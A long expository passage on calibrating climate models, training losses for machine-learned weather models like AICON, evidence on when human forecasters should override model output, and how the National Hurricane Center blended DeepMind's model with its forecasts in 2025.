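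A combination of parameter values can remain because it is good or because the emulator's predictions are still too uncertain to rule it out. Repeating the cycle separates the two cases. The hardest number to choose is the variance of the model's own error, which people have to set largely by judgment. They may exclude every combination if they set it too low and will exclude almost none if they set it too high.

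### What modellers automated in 2025

Four studies from 2025 tuned three models automatically. Bonnet and colleagues tuned ICON-A with a variant of history matching that leaves observational error out of the implausibility score and adjusts the cutoff to keep a fixed number of parameter combinations. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues tuned ICON-A with a simpler search that needs no emulator (*Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, 2025). Elsaesser, van Lier-Walqui and colleagues used a neural network to emulate the atmosphere of NASA's GISS ModelE (*Using machine learning to generate a GISS ModelE calibrated physics ensemble (CPE)*, 2025).

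| Study and model | Parameters | Search | Main choices people made | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet and colleagues, ICON-A | 6 to 10 at a time | Emulator, then the best of 80 ten-year runs | Targets, priorities, parameters for each stage | Winds |
| Grundner and colleagues, ICON-A | 24 | Repeated trials, with runs growing from 2 to 365 days | Targets and parameters | Polar cloud cover |
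| Elsaesser and colleagues, GISS ModelE | 45 | Neural-network emulator and statistical sampling | Parameters, 36 outputs, treatment of satellite errors | Satellite products that disagree |
| Liang and colleagues, GAMIL3 | 10 or 20 | Repeated trials to lower a misfit score | Targets, parameters, ranges, starting values | Energy surplus and cold northern oceans |

Cloud cover depended on which parameters Bonnet and colleagues tuned. They started with six that earlier modellers had tuned by hand. After two rounds of about 30 one-year runs, the energy balance was right but no combination produced enough cloud. They then switched to a set of seven parameters, guided by a sensitivity analysis and the unpublished history of the model's hand tuning, and cloud cover reached the observed range. But the new runs varied so widely that narrowing them down would have taken a lot of computing, so they based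 the next stage on the best setting from the second round.

A sensitivity analysis can also mislead modelers about which parameters to drop. Elsaesser and colleagues found that several parameters seemed unimportant in their first set of runs, but many of these were needed to find good combinations. Their search improved the model's shallow cumulus clouds and Amazon rainfall without making its radiation worse. Neither the default settings nor a broad sampling of combinations had achieved this. They submitted two quite different settings to CMIP6. Schneider (2025), an editor of the journal that published the work, considers this a step from theoretical research to practical use.

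The observations limited what the search could determine. Elsaesser and colleagues found that disagreements between satellite products strongly affected the best values for important parameters, including the fall speed of cloud ice. Yang (2023), who worked on the project, showed examples of these disagreements for rainfall and water vapour, and the team's score allows for them. But Elsaesser noted in conference slides that the uncertainties published with satellite data are often incomplete.

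Automatic tuning has not clearly beaten hand tuning. Bonnet and colleagues found their automatically tuned version of ICON-A largely comparable to the hand-tuned one, but its error in average wind stress over the Southern Ocean was about four times as large. The comparison is imperfect, because the hand-tuned version used cells 160 km wide and theirs used cells 80 km wide. Winds also vary so much from year to year that the effect of a parameter is hard to detect.

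Grundner and colleagues found that automatic tuning reduced ICON-A's error in reflected sunlight by 0.55 W/m² compared with hand tuning, but the maps of cloud cover errors looked almost the same. They then replaced the cloud cover formula with one that a program had derived from detailed simulations, and retuned the model. This reduced the global error in cloud cover by another 15%, and the error over the Southern Ocean by 76%. A better formula therefore improved cloud cover more than better parameters in the old one did. The model still had far too much cloud over Antarctica.

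A good score can mislead, as Liang and colleagues' tuning of the atmospheric model GAMIL3 shows. They needed only 29 model runs to tune ten parameters and 31 to tune twenty. Tuning twenty gave a lower misfit (2.9 against 3.5) and improved 25 of 34 variables instead of 24. But in a ten-year simulation, the model with twenty tuned parameters was notably less accurate than the default version for rainfall over land and heat emitted to space.

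Part of the trouble was that they had tuned to a single year, 2011, when a moderate La Niña was cooling the tropical Pacific. In the ten-parameter version, the simulation of air pressure over the tropical oceans improved by more than 20 standard errors in 2011 but became more than 10 standard errors worse over the decade. Tuning to five years would take five or six times as much computing. For variables that depend heavily on the state of the Pacific, I would not trust a setting that had been tested only on the year used to tune it.

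Liang and colleagues also started the search from three random points. These runs reached similar scores with very different settings, and some parameters ended up almost anywhere in their plausible range. In a 30-year simulation with a full ocean, both main versions were far more stable than the default but kept an energy surplus of about 2 W/m². About 1.4 W/m² of this arose because the code that solves the equations of motion does not conserve energy. In early tests, correcting the code reduced the surplus to about 0.5 W/m².

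### Errors that cancel

The two main versions of GAMIL3 reached a stable energy balance in different ways. The version with ten tuned parameters reflected less sunlight, and the one with twenty emitted less heat. At most one can have the right clouds, but the global energy balance alone is not enough to tell which.

Cancelling errors are more serious when they affect projections. Past warming depends on how strongly the climate responds to heating and on how much aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, have offset the greenhouse effect. Bonnet and colleagues give the example of a model that responds too weakly but also has too little aerosol cooling. The table shows how these errors can cancel, using invented numbers and ignoring the ocean's slow response.

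| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Past greenhouse heating (W/m²) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Past aerosol cooling (W/m²) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Warming per W/m² (°C) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Past warming (°C) | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Warming with 6 W/m² of greenhouse heating and clean air (°C) | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The models simulate the same past warming, but their projections of future warming differ by 0.9°C. Tuning to past warming cannot distinguish between them, but better measurements of aerosol cooling could.

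Hourdin and colleagues try to prevent such errors by tuning individual processes first. They run a single column of the atmospheric model and compare its clouds with those in a simulation fine enough to resolve the air motions. They discard parameter values that give poor clouds in the column before tuning the global model. This also saves computing, because a single column takes little to run. After they increased the model's vertical resolution, the method produced a tuning as good as their earlier manual one. The method still depends on the fine simulations being right and on the chosen cloud types representing the rest of the world.

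### Tuning to the warming record

In 2020 Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described an unusually open case of tuning a model to past warming. The older version of the Max Planck Institute's model had warmed too much over the 20th century, with a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of about 3.5°C. The sensitivity rose to about 7°C during development of the next version, MPI-ESM1.2. The team deliberately lowered it to about 3°C to match the observed warming, partly by changing how shallow clouds mix with the drier air around them.

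Mauritsen and Roeckner argued that some tuning to the record is practically unavoidable, so modellers might as well do it openly. Everyone who builds a climate model already knows how much the world has warmed. Mauritsen and colleagues had written in 2012 that a model unable to reproduce 20th-century warming would probably never be published. Another argument for tuning is that a model that greatly exaggerates past warming is a poor basis for projections.

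The main objection is that once modellers have tuned a model to the record, its match to that record is no longer independent evidence. Lowering the sensitivity could also compensate for an error in aerosol cooling, as in the table above. If many groups tune to the same record, their models may agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Modellers are divided. In a survey of 23 modellers reported by Mauritsen and Roeckner, 35% rated 20th-century warming as very important or decisive in model development, and 30% would not consider it at all.

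Data used to tune a model can still provide evidence against it. Cloud cover was a tuning target for ICON-A, but no combination of the first six parameters gave enough cloud, and that failure was informative. The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued in 2013 that the same data can legitimately be used both to calibrate and to test climate models, because some models fit the data better than others even after calibration. This is right, but a good fit is weak evidence when a model is flexible enough to match the record for the wrong reasons.

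Modellers can therefore defend tuning to observed warming if they aim to produce a useful projection and disclose the tuning, but they then need other evidence that the model is right. The same problem affects attempts to weight whole climate models by past performance. Bonnet and colleagues checked five variables that they had not tuned, including rainfall and cloud ice, and most fell within the range of observations. Surface temperature was an easy test because the runs used observed sea surface temperatures.

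### Loss functions in machine-learned weather models

The developers of a machine-learned weather model do not set its millions of internal numbers by hand, but they do choose the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce. Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, brought its global model AICON into full operational use in March 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, trained it with a weighted squared error, much like the misfit score for climate models:

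loss = (1/N) × Σ w × (forecast − target)²

The sum covers every place, variable and height, and N is a scaling factor. Göcke and colleagues gave pressure a weight of 15, temperature 1 and wind 0.1, and made errors near the ground count up to five times as much as errors at the top of the model. They chose the values so that all variables would contribute about equally after the first training step. That is a reasonable starting point, but someone who mainly needs wind forecasts might prefer different weights.

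The weights given to variables in training can have unexpected effects. At long range, AICON produces unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coasts. Early versions of ECMWF's AIFS had a similar problem, and its developers eventually dealt with it by giving soil moisture less weight.

Training on squared error also tends to make a model smooth out the weather. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, and none on the other. A forecast that picks one town has no error half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 40 mm in both towns, a squared error of 3,200, so its average squared error is 1,600. A forecast of 20 mm in both towns always has a squared error of 800 (400 + 400). Training will favour the second forecast, although it describes something that cannot happen and hides the risk of heavy rain.

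The effect grows with forecast range because the storm could end up in more places. This matters for multi-step training, in which a model makes a forecast, uses it as the starting point for the next one and learns from the errors at every step. Many developers train this way because it improves scores for later days.

Göcke and colleagues gave a coarse version of AICON, with a 52 km grid, extra training on 24-hour forecasts made of eight three-hour steps, then ran it for June 2025. It had smaller errors than ICON, the service's physics-based model, for most variables above the surface in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. But it lost detail in weather features smaller than about 1,000 km. The team decided to train the full 13 km version on single three-hour steps only.

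McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) found the expected trade-off between keeping small-scale detail and limiting errors in *WP-MIP*, a comparison of weather models supported by the World Meteorological Organization. AICON kept more small-scale detail than any other machine-learned model, partly because of its finer grid and training data, but its errors grew faster. The China Meteorological Administration's model, trained on forecasts up to ten days ahead, had the smallest errors after day 7 but weakened even patterns about 8,000 km across.

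Single-step training reduces the smoothing but doesn't remove it, because each step still uses squared error. AICON's forecasts remain smoother than ICON's. They are often better than ICON's for surface weather in the first few days, but worse for surface pressure after about day 2. When Typhoon Sinlaku intensified in April 2026, both models underestimated its strength, AICON by more than ICON.

The service's forecasters compared AICON with other models almost daily from September 2025, mostly for central Europe and up to three days ahead. They found it about as good as ICON and useful in practice, though it tended to underpredict strong winds. Göcke and colleagues consider this support for their training strategy, but the forecasters had no full-resolution version with multi-step training to compare AICON with. The direct evidence for that strategy is still the test on the coarse model.

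Some weather services combine machine-learned and physics-based models to avoid relying on the loss function alone. In the hybrid systems that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared, a machine-learned forecast steers the large-scale weather in a physics-based model, which supplies the smaller features. The hybrids recovered much of the detail missing from the machine-learned forecasts, but their temperature errors about 5 km above the ground were 0.1–0.2°C larger, partly because the hybrids smoothed the weather less.

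## When a forecaster should change a model's forecast

A forecaster has to decide whether to issue a model's forecast unchanged or override it. Psychologists studied this kind of choice long before weather services had good models, and most of their results favoured leaving a formula's prediction unchanged.

### The case against overrides

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it the same way every time. He reviewed about 20 studies in which both had the same information, on questions such as whether a prisoner on parole would stay out of jail, and found that the people never did better than the formula.

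By 1996 the evidence had grown to 136 studies. Grove and Meehl reviewed them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always did as well as people or better. Four years later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, measured the gap by pooling the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while people did substantially better in 6–16%. The judges' experience made little difference.

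Much of the formulas' advantage seems to come from consistency. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that even formulas with random weights usually beat the experts, as long as each weight had the right sign.

We should be careful about applying this to weather. The studies were about health and human behaviour, where people may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, if they ever do. Most also compared people's predictions with a formula's, whereas a forecaster sees the model's answer before deciding. A 1984 study of brain disease by Leli and Filskov came closer to a forecaster's situation. A formula classified 83% of cases correctly, and experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly from the same test results. When the clinicians could also see the formula's answer, they reached 75%, which was still lower than if they had copied it every time.

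### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for an exception to following the formula. Suppose a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and habits to give a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. A sensible forecaster who learned that the professor broke a leg this morning would lower that forecast. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that its data contained none.

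The example works because the fact is certain, its effect is large and obvious, and the formula does not include it. Most reasons for an override are weaker, such as a feeling that a model "looks too warm" or a memory of one occasion when it was. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones.

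Weather forecasters sometimes know a relevant fact that the model lacks (a "broken leg"), because new observations keep arriving after a model run has started. An unexpected morning cloud that may lead to fog is one example. Such a fact is no longer a reason to change the forecast once a newer run has used the same observations. A forecaster who still adjusts for the cloud that evening may be correcting an error that the model no longer makes.

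### Sales forecasts in four companies

Some of the best field evidence on overrides comes from business. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Software produced each forecast, and planners could change it, usually because they knew of something like a coming promotion. The changes improved average accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

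The earlier working paper *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) shows how often planners at these companies, three manufacturers and a retailer, at least changed the forecast in the right direction. "Small" here means smaller than the median change in the same direction.

| Changes in the right direction | Small, upward | Large, upward | Small, downward | Large, downward |
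|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

The retailer's small upward changes improved the forecast less than half the time. Overall, its upward changes raised the median error from 21% to 43%, while its downward changes reduced it from 25% to 21%. Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference to optimism about sales. A weather forecaster who is afraid of missing a storm could similarly start to predict heavy rain too often.

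Changing a forecast reduces its error only if the change is in the right direction and less than twice the size needed. If a forecast of 100 should have been 110, raising it by less than 20 reduces the error, and raising it by more than 20 increases it. The planners' changes consistently improved accuracy when they were in the right direction but too small. Upward changes that were in the right direction but too large increased the average error.

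Large changes probably helped most because planners made them when they had strong information, and made small ones when they had little more than a feeling. It would therefore be a mistake to make a small change bigger in the hope of improving it, and it is usually better to leave the forecast alone.

The software's forecasts were also easy to improve on. For the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than either the software's forecast or the planners' adjusted version. Some of the planners' successful changes may therefore have corrected errors that a better model would not have made.

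### Rain and temperature forecasts in the United States

The same question about the baseline arises in weather forecasting. In 2014 Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, scored the forecasters at a national centre of the US weather service. For rain they used the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

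Suppose a forecast correctly places an inch of rain in 25 grid squares, misses it in 35 and wrongly predicts it in 40. Its score is 25/100, or 0.25. The main US global model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), had the same score in 2012 for an inch of rain over the first day. A forecast 20–40% better would score 0.30 to 0.35.

The forecasters' results depended heavily on what they were compared with.

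| Forecast | Baseline | Forecasters' result |
|---|---|---|
| An inch of rain, day 1, two decades to 2012 | Raw output of two US models | 20–40% better |
| An inch of rain, day 1, 2008–2012 | Raw output of ECMWF's single forecast | 5–15% better |
| An inch of rain, days 1 and 3, 2012 | Bias-corrected ensemble | No significant difference |
| Maximum temperature, days 3, 5 and 7, 2007–2012 | Statistically corrected GFS | 4–5% better than a run released four hours later |
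| Maximum temperature, days 5–7, 2012 | Bias-corrected average of ECMWF's ensemble | Significantly worse |

The forecasters clearly improved on raw model output, but they had newer observations, because their overnight rain forecast came out at 10:00 UTC, three to seven hours after the model runs used for comparison. They did not improve on the bias-corrected ensemble, which was ready at 09:00. That was true even for three inches of rain, the kind of extreme weather in which people often expect forecasters to be most useful.

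However, the bias-corrected ensemble was also partly human work. The centre adjusted the ensemble's nine tuning parameters about every six weeks, based on recent scores. People who tuned the correction did about as well as people who redrew the rain maps each day, presumably with much less effort. This is a good reason to devote staff time to statistical correction before overrides.

The temperature forecasts fit the broken-leg idea better. When forecasters changed the statistically corrected GFS forecast by at least 4.4°C, which was rare, they reduced the error by about 15% on average. Small changes reduced it by only about 5%. They still helped, unlike the retailer's small upward changes, perhaps because the forecasters could also see ECMWF's model, which was often better. Novak and colleagues did not show that large changes would also have beaten the best corrected guidance, and said more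 evidence was needed.

There were reasons to expect that some of the forecasters' changes would improve the model's forecast. Statistical correction has few similar cases to learn from in unusual weather. The forecasters at the centre had also nearly doubled their advantage over ECMWF's model in five years, which the paper attributed partly to starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confidence was high. In 2017, Novak called the evidence on human editing "decidedly mixed" in *Trends in the Evolving Role of the Forecaster*. He saw forecasters moving towards fewer, more important interventions and towards helping people use the forecasts.

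### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

These results are old. At its 2012 rate of improvement, the GFS would have matched the forecasters' 2012 score for an inch of rain in about 2025. Machine-learned models have arrived since then, but they struggle with sharp detail and record-breaking weather, which suggests that overrides might still help there.

The recent evidence is thin. *Community HydroAgent* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons from 2025 and 2026 in which flood forecasting systems that involve forecasters consistently beat machine-learned models running alone. But such systems generally use physical models of the river basin too, so we can't credit the whole difference to people. Taimar Ala, who directs Estonia's Environmental Agency, told ERR News in *Weatherman* that human expertise improves model forecasts by 10% and sometimes by 18%, but did not say which models or measure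 this was based on.

Google's model outperformed the official human forecasts for Atlantic hurricanes in 2025, according to preliminary figures reported by Jacobs (2025) in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*. But *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) found that adding forecasters' written discussions to a machine-learned model's inputs cut its 24-hour wind error by 10%.

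Other evaluations collected people's opinions of the models. In blind ratings presented by NOAA (2025), participants preferred all but one of the machine-learned models to the operational GFS. The German forecasters also viewed AICON favourably, but Göcke and colleagues report that the evaluation used no quantitative measures. Neither evaluation shows whether a forecaster who sees a machine-learned forecast can improve it.

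Individual storms also do not settle when a forecaster should change a model's forecast. Before the New York blizzard of February 2026, the GFS, a physics-based model, consistently predicted a major snowstorm. Many forecasters distrusted it because of its past performance and because no other model predicted such a severe storm, so they waited until two days before the snow to warn of more than a foot. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) said that traditional models had done better than machine-learned ones, which had predicted the storm with less certainty. *How AI Beat the Old Guard* (2026) said the opposite, because five days ahead ECMWF's machine-learned model had shown heavy snow while its physics-based one showed no storm.

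Both accounts can be accurate, since they compare different models on different days. In this storm the outlier was right, even though a common rule for overrides is to remove outliers from a blend of models, and Novak and colleagues count doing so among the useful things forecasters do. To find out whether distrusting outliers helps in general, someone has to score every time forecasters did it, including the times nobody wrote about.

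### A procedure for overrides

A forecasting service can make its overrides testable with four steps.

1. **Name the fact that the model lacks.** "The model's starting state shows bare ground, but 10 cm of snow has fallen" is a reason for a change. "It looks too warm" is not. The forecaster should also check that no newer run or statistical correction already accounts for the fact, or the forecast will include its effect twice.
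2. **Estimate its effect.** The forecaster looks up similar past cases and works out how far the model was wrong, then allows for the chance that the effect will not appear this time.
3. **Record the reason before the outcome is known.** The entry should include the untouched model forecast, the best automatic guidance then available, the issued forecast and the expected effect.
4. **Score the override later.** The gain is the error of the untouched forecast minus the error of the issued one. A negative gain means that the override did harm.

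The second step often leads to a smaller change than the forecaster first planned. Suppose that on clear nights with fresh snow, the model's minimum temperature has been 4°C too high. Tonight there is a 25% chance that cloud will arrive and cancel the effect. The expected error is 0.75 × 4, or 3°C, so the forecaster should lower the minimum by 3°C. Over many such nights, this would give an average squared error of 3, compared with 4 for the full change and 12 for no change.

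Past cases are easier to use if someone has organised them. Yang and colleagues built a flood forecasting system that uses language models. It compares each coming flood with similar past ones to estimate a likely range for its peak. With a 5% tolerance, the range contained the actual peak in 10 of 14 floods. The system stores each judgment in a file and pauses three times for an expert's approval.

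A record of forecasters' reasons for changing the model's forecast is useful even before anyone has scored the changes. If the same reason appears 30 times in a winter, it is no longer a rare exception, and the service should build it into the model or the statistical correction.

A forecaster's changes are easier to score in weather than in many other subjects, because a weather forecast does not change the weather. We can score the model's original forecast and the forecaster's revised one against the same outcome. In medicine, we never find out what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Epidemic forecasts are harder to score than weather forecasts because people may become more cautious after reading them, which could change the outcome.

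Forecasters may not change their behaviour when they see the scores. Fildes and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Someone therefore needs the authority to stop a type of override that keeps making forecasts worse.

### Working through an audit

Suppose a service reviews 200 temperature overrides from the past year and finds the following.

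| Overrides | Number | Average change in error | Total change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 150 | +0.1°C | +15°C |
| Large | 50 | −0.8°C | −40°C |
| All | 200 | −0.125°C | −25°C |

The overrides improved the forecasts by a mean of 0.125°C. Without the 150 small changes, the total gain would have been 40°C, or 0.2°C for each of the 200 forecasts. The small changes took a lot of work and cancelled more than a third of that gain. Comparing 0.125°C with the 0.8°C gained from each large override is misleading, because the first figure is an average over all 200 forecasts and the second covers only the 50 large overrides.

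The audit can also show why the small changes failed. Suppose each was 0.5°C and the model's errors were always at least that large. A change in the right direction then removes 0.5°C of error, and one in the wrong direction adds 0.5°C. An average loss of 0.1°C means that the forecasters chose the right direction in only 60 of the 150 cases:

(60 × 0.5 − 90 × 0.5) / 150 = −0.1°C

Whether the loss of 0.1°C could be due to chance depends on how many of the 150 cases are independent. If they all were, the standard error of the average would be about 0.04°C, and the loss would be hard to explain by chance. But forecasters often make the same change at several stations on the same day. If the 150 changes came from only 30 spells of weather, the standard error would be closer to 0.09°C, and the service should collect another year of data before drawing a firm conclusion. It should also fix the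 boundary between small and large overrides before looking at the new results, because if it tries enough boundaries, one of them will make the large overrides look good by chance.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose statistical correction alone would have removed 0.7°C of the error in each of the 50 large cases and made no difference in the others. The forecasters then removed only another 0.1°C in each large case, or 5°C in total, while their small changes still added 15°C of error. Compared with the corrected forecast, the overrides increased the error by an average of 0.05°C. A service that had saved only the raw output could not make this comparison.

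If the audit holds up, the service should discourage small changes, though Novak and colleagues note a concern that forecasters may get worse at spotting the important cases as automation increases. The service should make an exception for forecasts close to a threshold that people act on. Changing a minimum temperature from 0.3°C to −0.2°C barely affects the average error, but it may decide whether a council salts the roads. The service can mark such cases in the record and score them by whether the forecast led to the right decision.

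## How models and forecasters were blended for hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Every year the US National Hurricane Center compares the accuracy of its own forecasts with that of the models its forecasters used, for the same storms at the same times. This makes hurricanes a good test of what people add to models that are already good. In 2025 the center began using a machine-learned model from Google DeepMind, which was more accurate than the center's own forecasts over much of the forecast range.

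### How the center makes a forecast

While a storm is active, the center issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's position and strongest winds at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. A hurricane specialist estimates the storm's current position and strength from satellite images and often from aircraft flying through it. Software shifts earlier model runs to this position. It accepts runs up to 12 hours old, according to Cangialosi and colleagues, so models that run only twice a day can still contribute.

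The specialist compares the individual models with the consensus aids, which combine several forecasts. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) lists what goes into each aid. Some are plain averages, such as TVCN, which uses up to six track forecasts. HCCA, a more elaborate aid, weights its 11 members by their past performance and is designed to remove their biases.

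The specialist then decides what to issue without a set formula. The specialist can follow an aid, lean towards one model, or stay close to the previous forecast until a change in the models looks real. The center calls the result its official forecast and usually publishes a discussion of the uncertainty with it.

### Why a blend can beat its best member

Averaging helps because models make different mistakes. If one model puts a storm 50 miles too far east and another puts it 30 miles too far west, their average is 10 miles too far east. If both are too far east, the average is less accurate than the better forecast.

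Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many storms. Let s₁ and s₂ be their typical (root-mean-square) errors and r the correlation between those errors. If the first forecast gets a weight of w and the second gets 1 − w, then:

blend error² = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best weight for the first forecast:

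w = (s₂² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

Putting that weight back into the first equation gives the smallest error a blend can reach:

smallest error² = s₁²s₂²(1 − r²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

If two forecasts have errors of 100 and 130 nautical miles, and those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the better forecast is (16,900 − 6,500) / (26,900 − 13,000), or about 0.75. The blend's error is then about 95 nautical miles. The table shows how the answer changes with the correlation.

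| Correlation | Best weight for the better forecast | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 79 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.77 | 1.00 | 100 | 108 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 96 | 112 |

The weaker forecast should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below s₁/s₂, which is 100/130, or 0.77. Above that, the weaker forecast tends to miss in the same direction as the better one but by more, so the formula gives it a negative weight, which moves the blend away from it. This is risky in practice. If someone chose the weights for a correlation of 0.9 and the true figure was 0.7, the blend's error would be 114 miles, compared with 100 miles for the better forecast alone.

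Equal weights are less efficient than the best weights, and in this example they beat the better forecast only if the correlation is below about 0.5. But they avoid the risk of heavily favouring the wrong model. The best weights are hard to estimate because there are few storms each year to learn from and the models keep changing. According to slides from NOAA, the best model also often varies from season to season.

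The correlation also explains why adding a new kind of model can improve a blend more than adding another good model of the old kind. If six forecasts each have an error of 100 miles, and those errors have correlations of 0.5, the average of the forecasts has an error of 76 miles. Averaging an unlimited number of such forecasts would only reduce the error to 71 miles. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says machine-learned and physics-based models make different types of errors, which makes them useful to blend.

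### The 2025 season

The table gives average track errors, in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues' verification of the season. The simple consensus is TVCN, which has a separate version for each ocean.

| | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| DeepMind | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
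| HCCA | 20.5 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| Simple consensus | 23.0 | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 139.6 | 189.7 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 18.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| DeepMind | 18.3 | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| HCCA | 17.9 | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| Simple consensus | 17.5 | 26.8 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 91.4 | 128.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours. At 48 hours, the model's skill score was 78% and the official forecast's was 74%. This gap looks small because both forecasts were far better than the simple baseline, but the model's error was 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's from 24 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the model was ahead from 48 to 120 hours, and its error was 27% smaller at 96 hours.

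The samples are small at long range, with 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm are also far from independent. The DeepMind model was not available at the start of the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. But a larger study in *Nature*, by DeepMind researchers and forecasters from the center, had a similar result. It covered more than 200 cyclones and found that the model gave about a day more warning than earlier models, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026).

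In its list of models, revised in June 2026, the center still says that official forecasts have smaller average errors than any individual model, and Hogsett says much the same. Official forecasts were more accurate on average than the older Atlantic models over 2023–25, but not more accurate than DeepMind's track forecasts in 2025.

The official forecasts beat the consensus aids at most ranges, by up to 7% against HCCA in the Atlantic. Some of this advantage may have come from better input rather than the specialists' judgment, because the specialists could see DeepMind's model, which the consensus aids did not yet include. A fairer baseline would be HCCA rebuilt for 2025 with the DeepMind model in it.

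The official forecast and DeepMind's model were close on intensity, the strength of a storm's winds. In the center's like-for-like comparison, the model beat the official Atlantic forecast at only three of the eight forecast ranges, each time by less than a knot. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported instead that the model was better at most ranges in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight.

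Forecasters also did well on rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's strongest winds within 24 hours. Over 2023–25 the official forecasts caught a larger share of these episodes than the models available in real time, and had a higher critical success index, which is calculated the same way as the threat score for rain. But DeepMind's model ran in only the last of those three seasons, so this doesn't show that forecasters detect rapid intensification better than that model does. For the 2025 Atlantic cases alone, the National Hurricane Center's *What the Models Are Telling Us* says the center beat "just about all of the models".

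### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots (185 mph), tying the Atlantic record for strength at landfall. Michael Brennan, director of the National Hurricane Center, later said that the center's forecasters had been more accurate than the AI forecasts as Jamaica prepared for the storm, according to WLRN's *Hurricane season arrives with new forecast tools, ongoing worries about research cuts*. That claim is the reporter's paraphrase, and Brennan's quoted words are about how early the center predicted the storm's rapid intensification.

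The center's own slides support the claim for intensity but not for track. In *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Reinhart reports that the official forecasts of Melissa's intensity had smaller errors than all the models up to 96 hours ahead. For track, Reinhart calls DeepMind's model the top performer, "comparable to or slightly better than" the official forecast.

The National Hurricane Center and Google DeepMind's model both forecast Hurricane Melissa very well. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the center predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026) says that the company's model was by then giving an 80% chance of a landfall there at Category 5, the highest category. The official track forecast made four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. The center forecast a Category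 5 landfall nearly three days ahead.

The forecasters had seen the model's forecasts, so this was not a contest between people and a model. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that they cited the model as a reason for their confidence, both at the time and after the season. By the time of Melissa, the center was "routinely deferring" to DeepMind's model, according to Norcross (2025), in *Reflecting on hurricane season 2025*.

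When a specialist makes the official forecast by blending DeepMind's forecast with other information, the other information helped if the official forecast is better than the model's, and the specialist gave the model too little weight if it is worse. Neither result shows how well the specialist would have done without the model.

The model relies on human work too. Its training data include a worldwide archive of past storms, which analysts reconstructed in much the same way as the center's best tracks. The center also helped Google train the model, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*.

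In a cleaner test, a second specialist would write a forecast without seeing the DeepMind model's, then revise it after seeing the model's. Scoring both versions would show how the model affected the specialist's accuracy. Comparing the revised version with an automatic blend of the same inputs would show what the specialist's judgment added.

### Adding the model to the consensus aids

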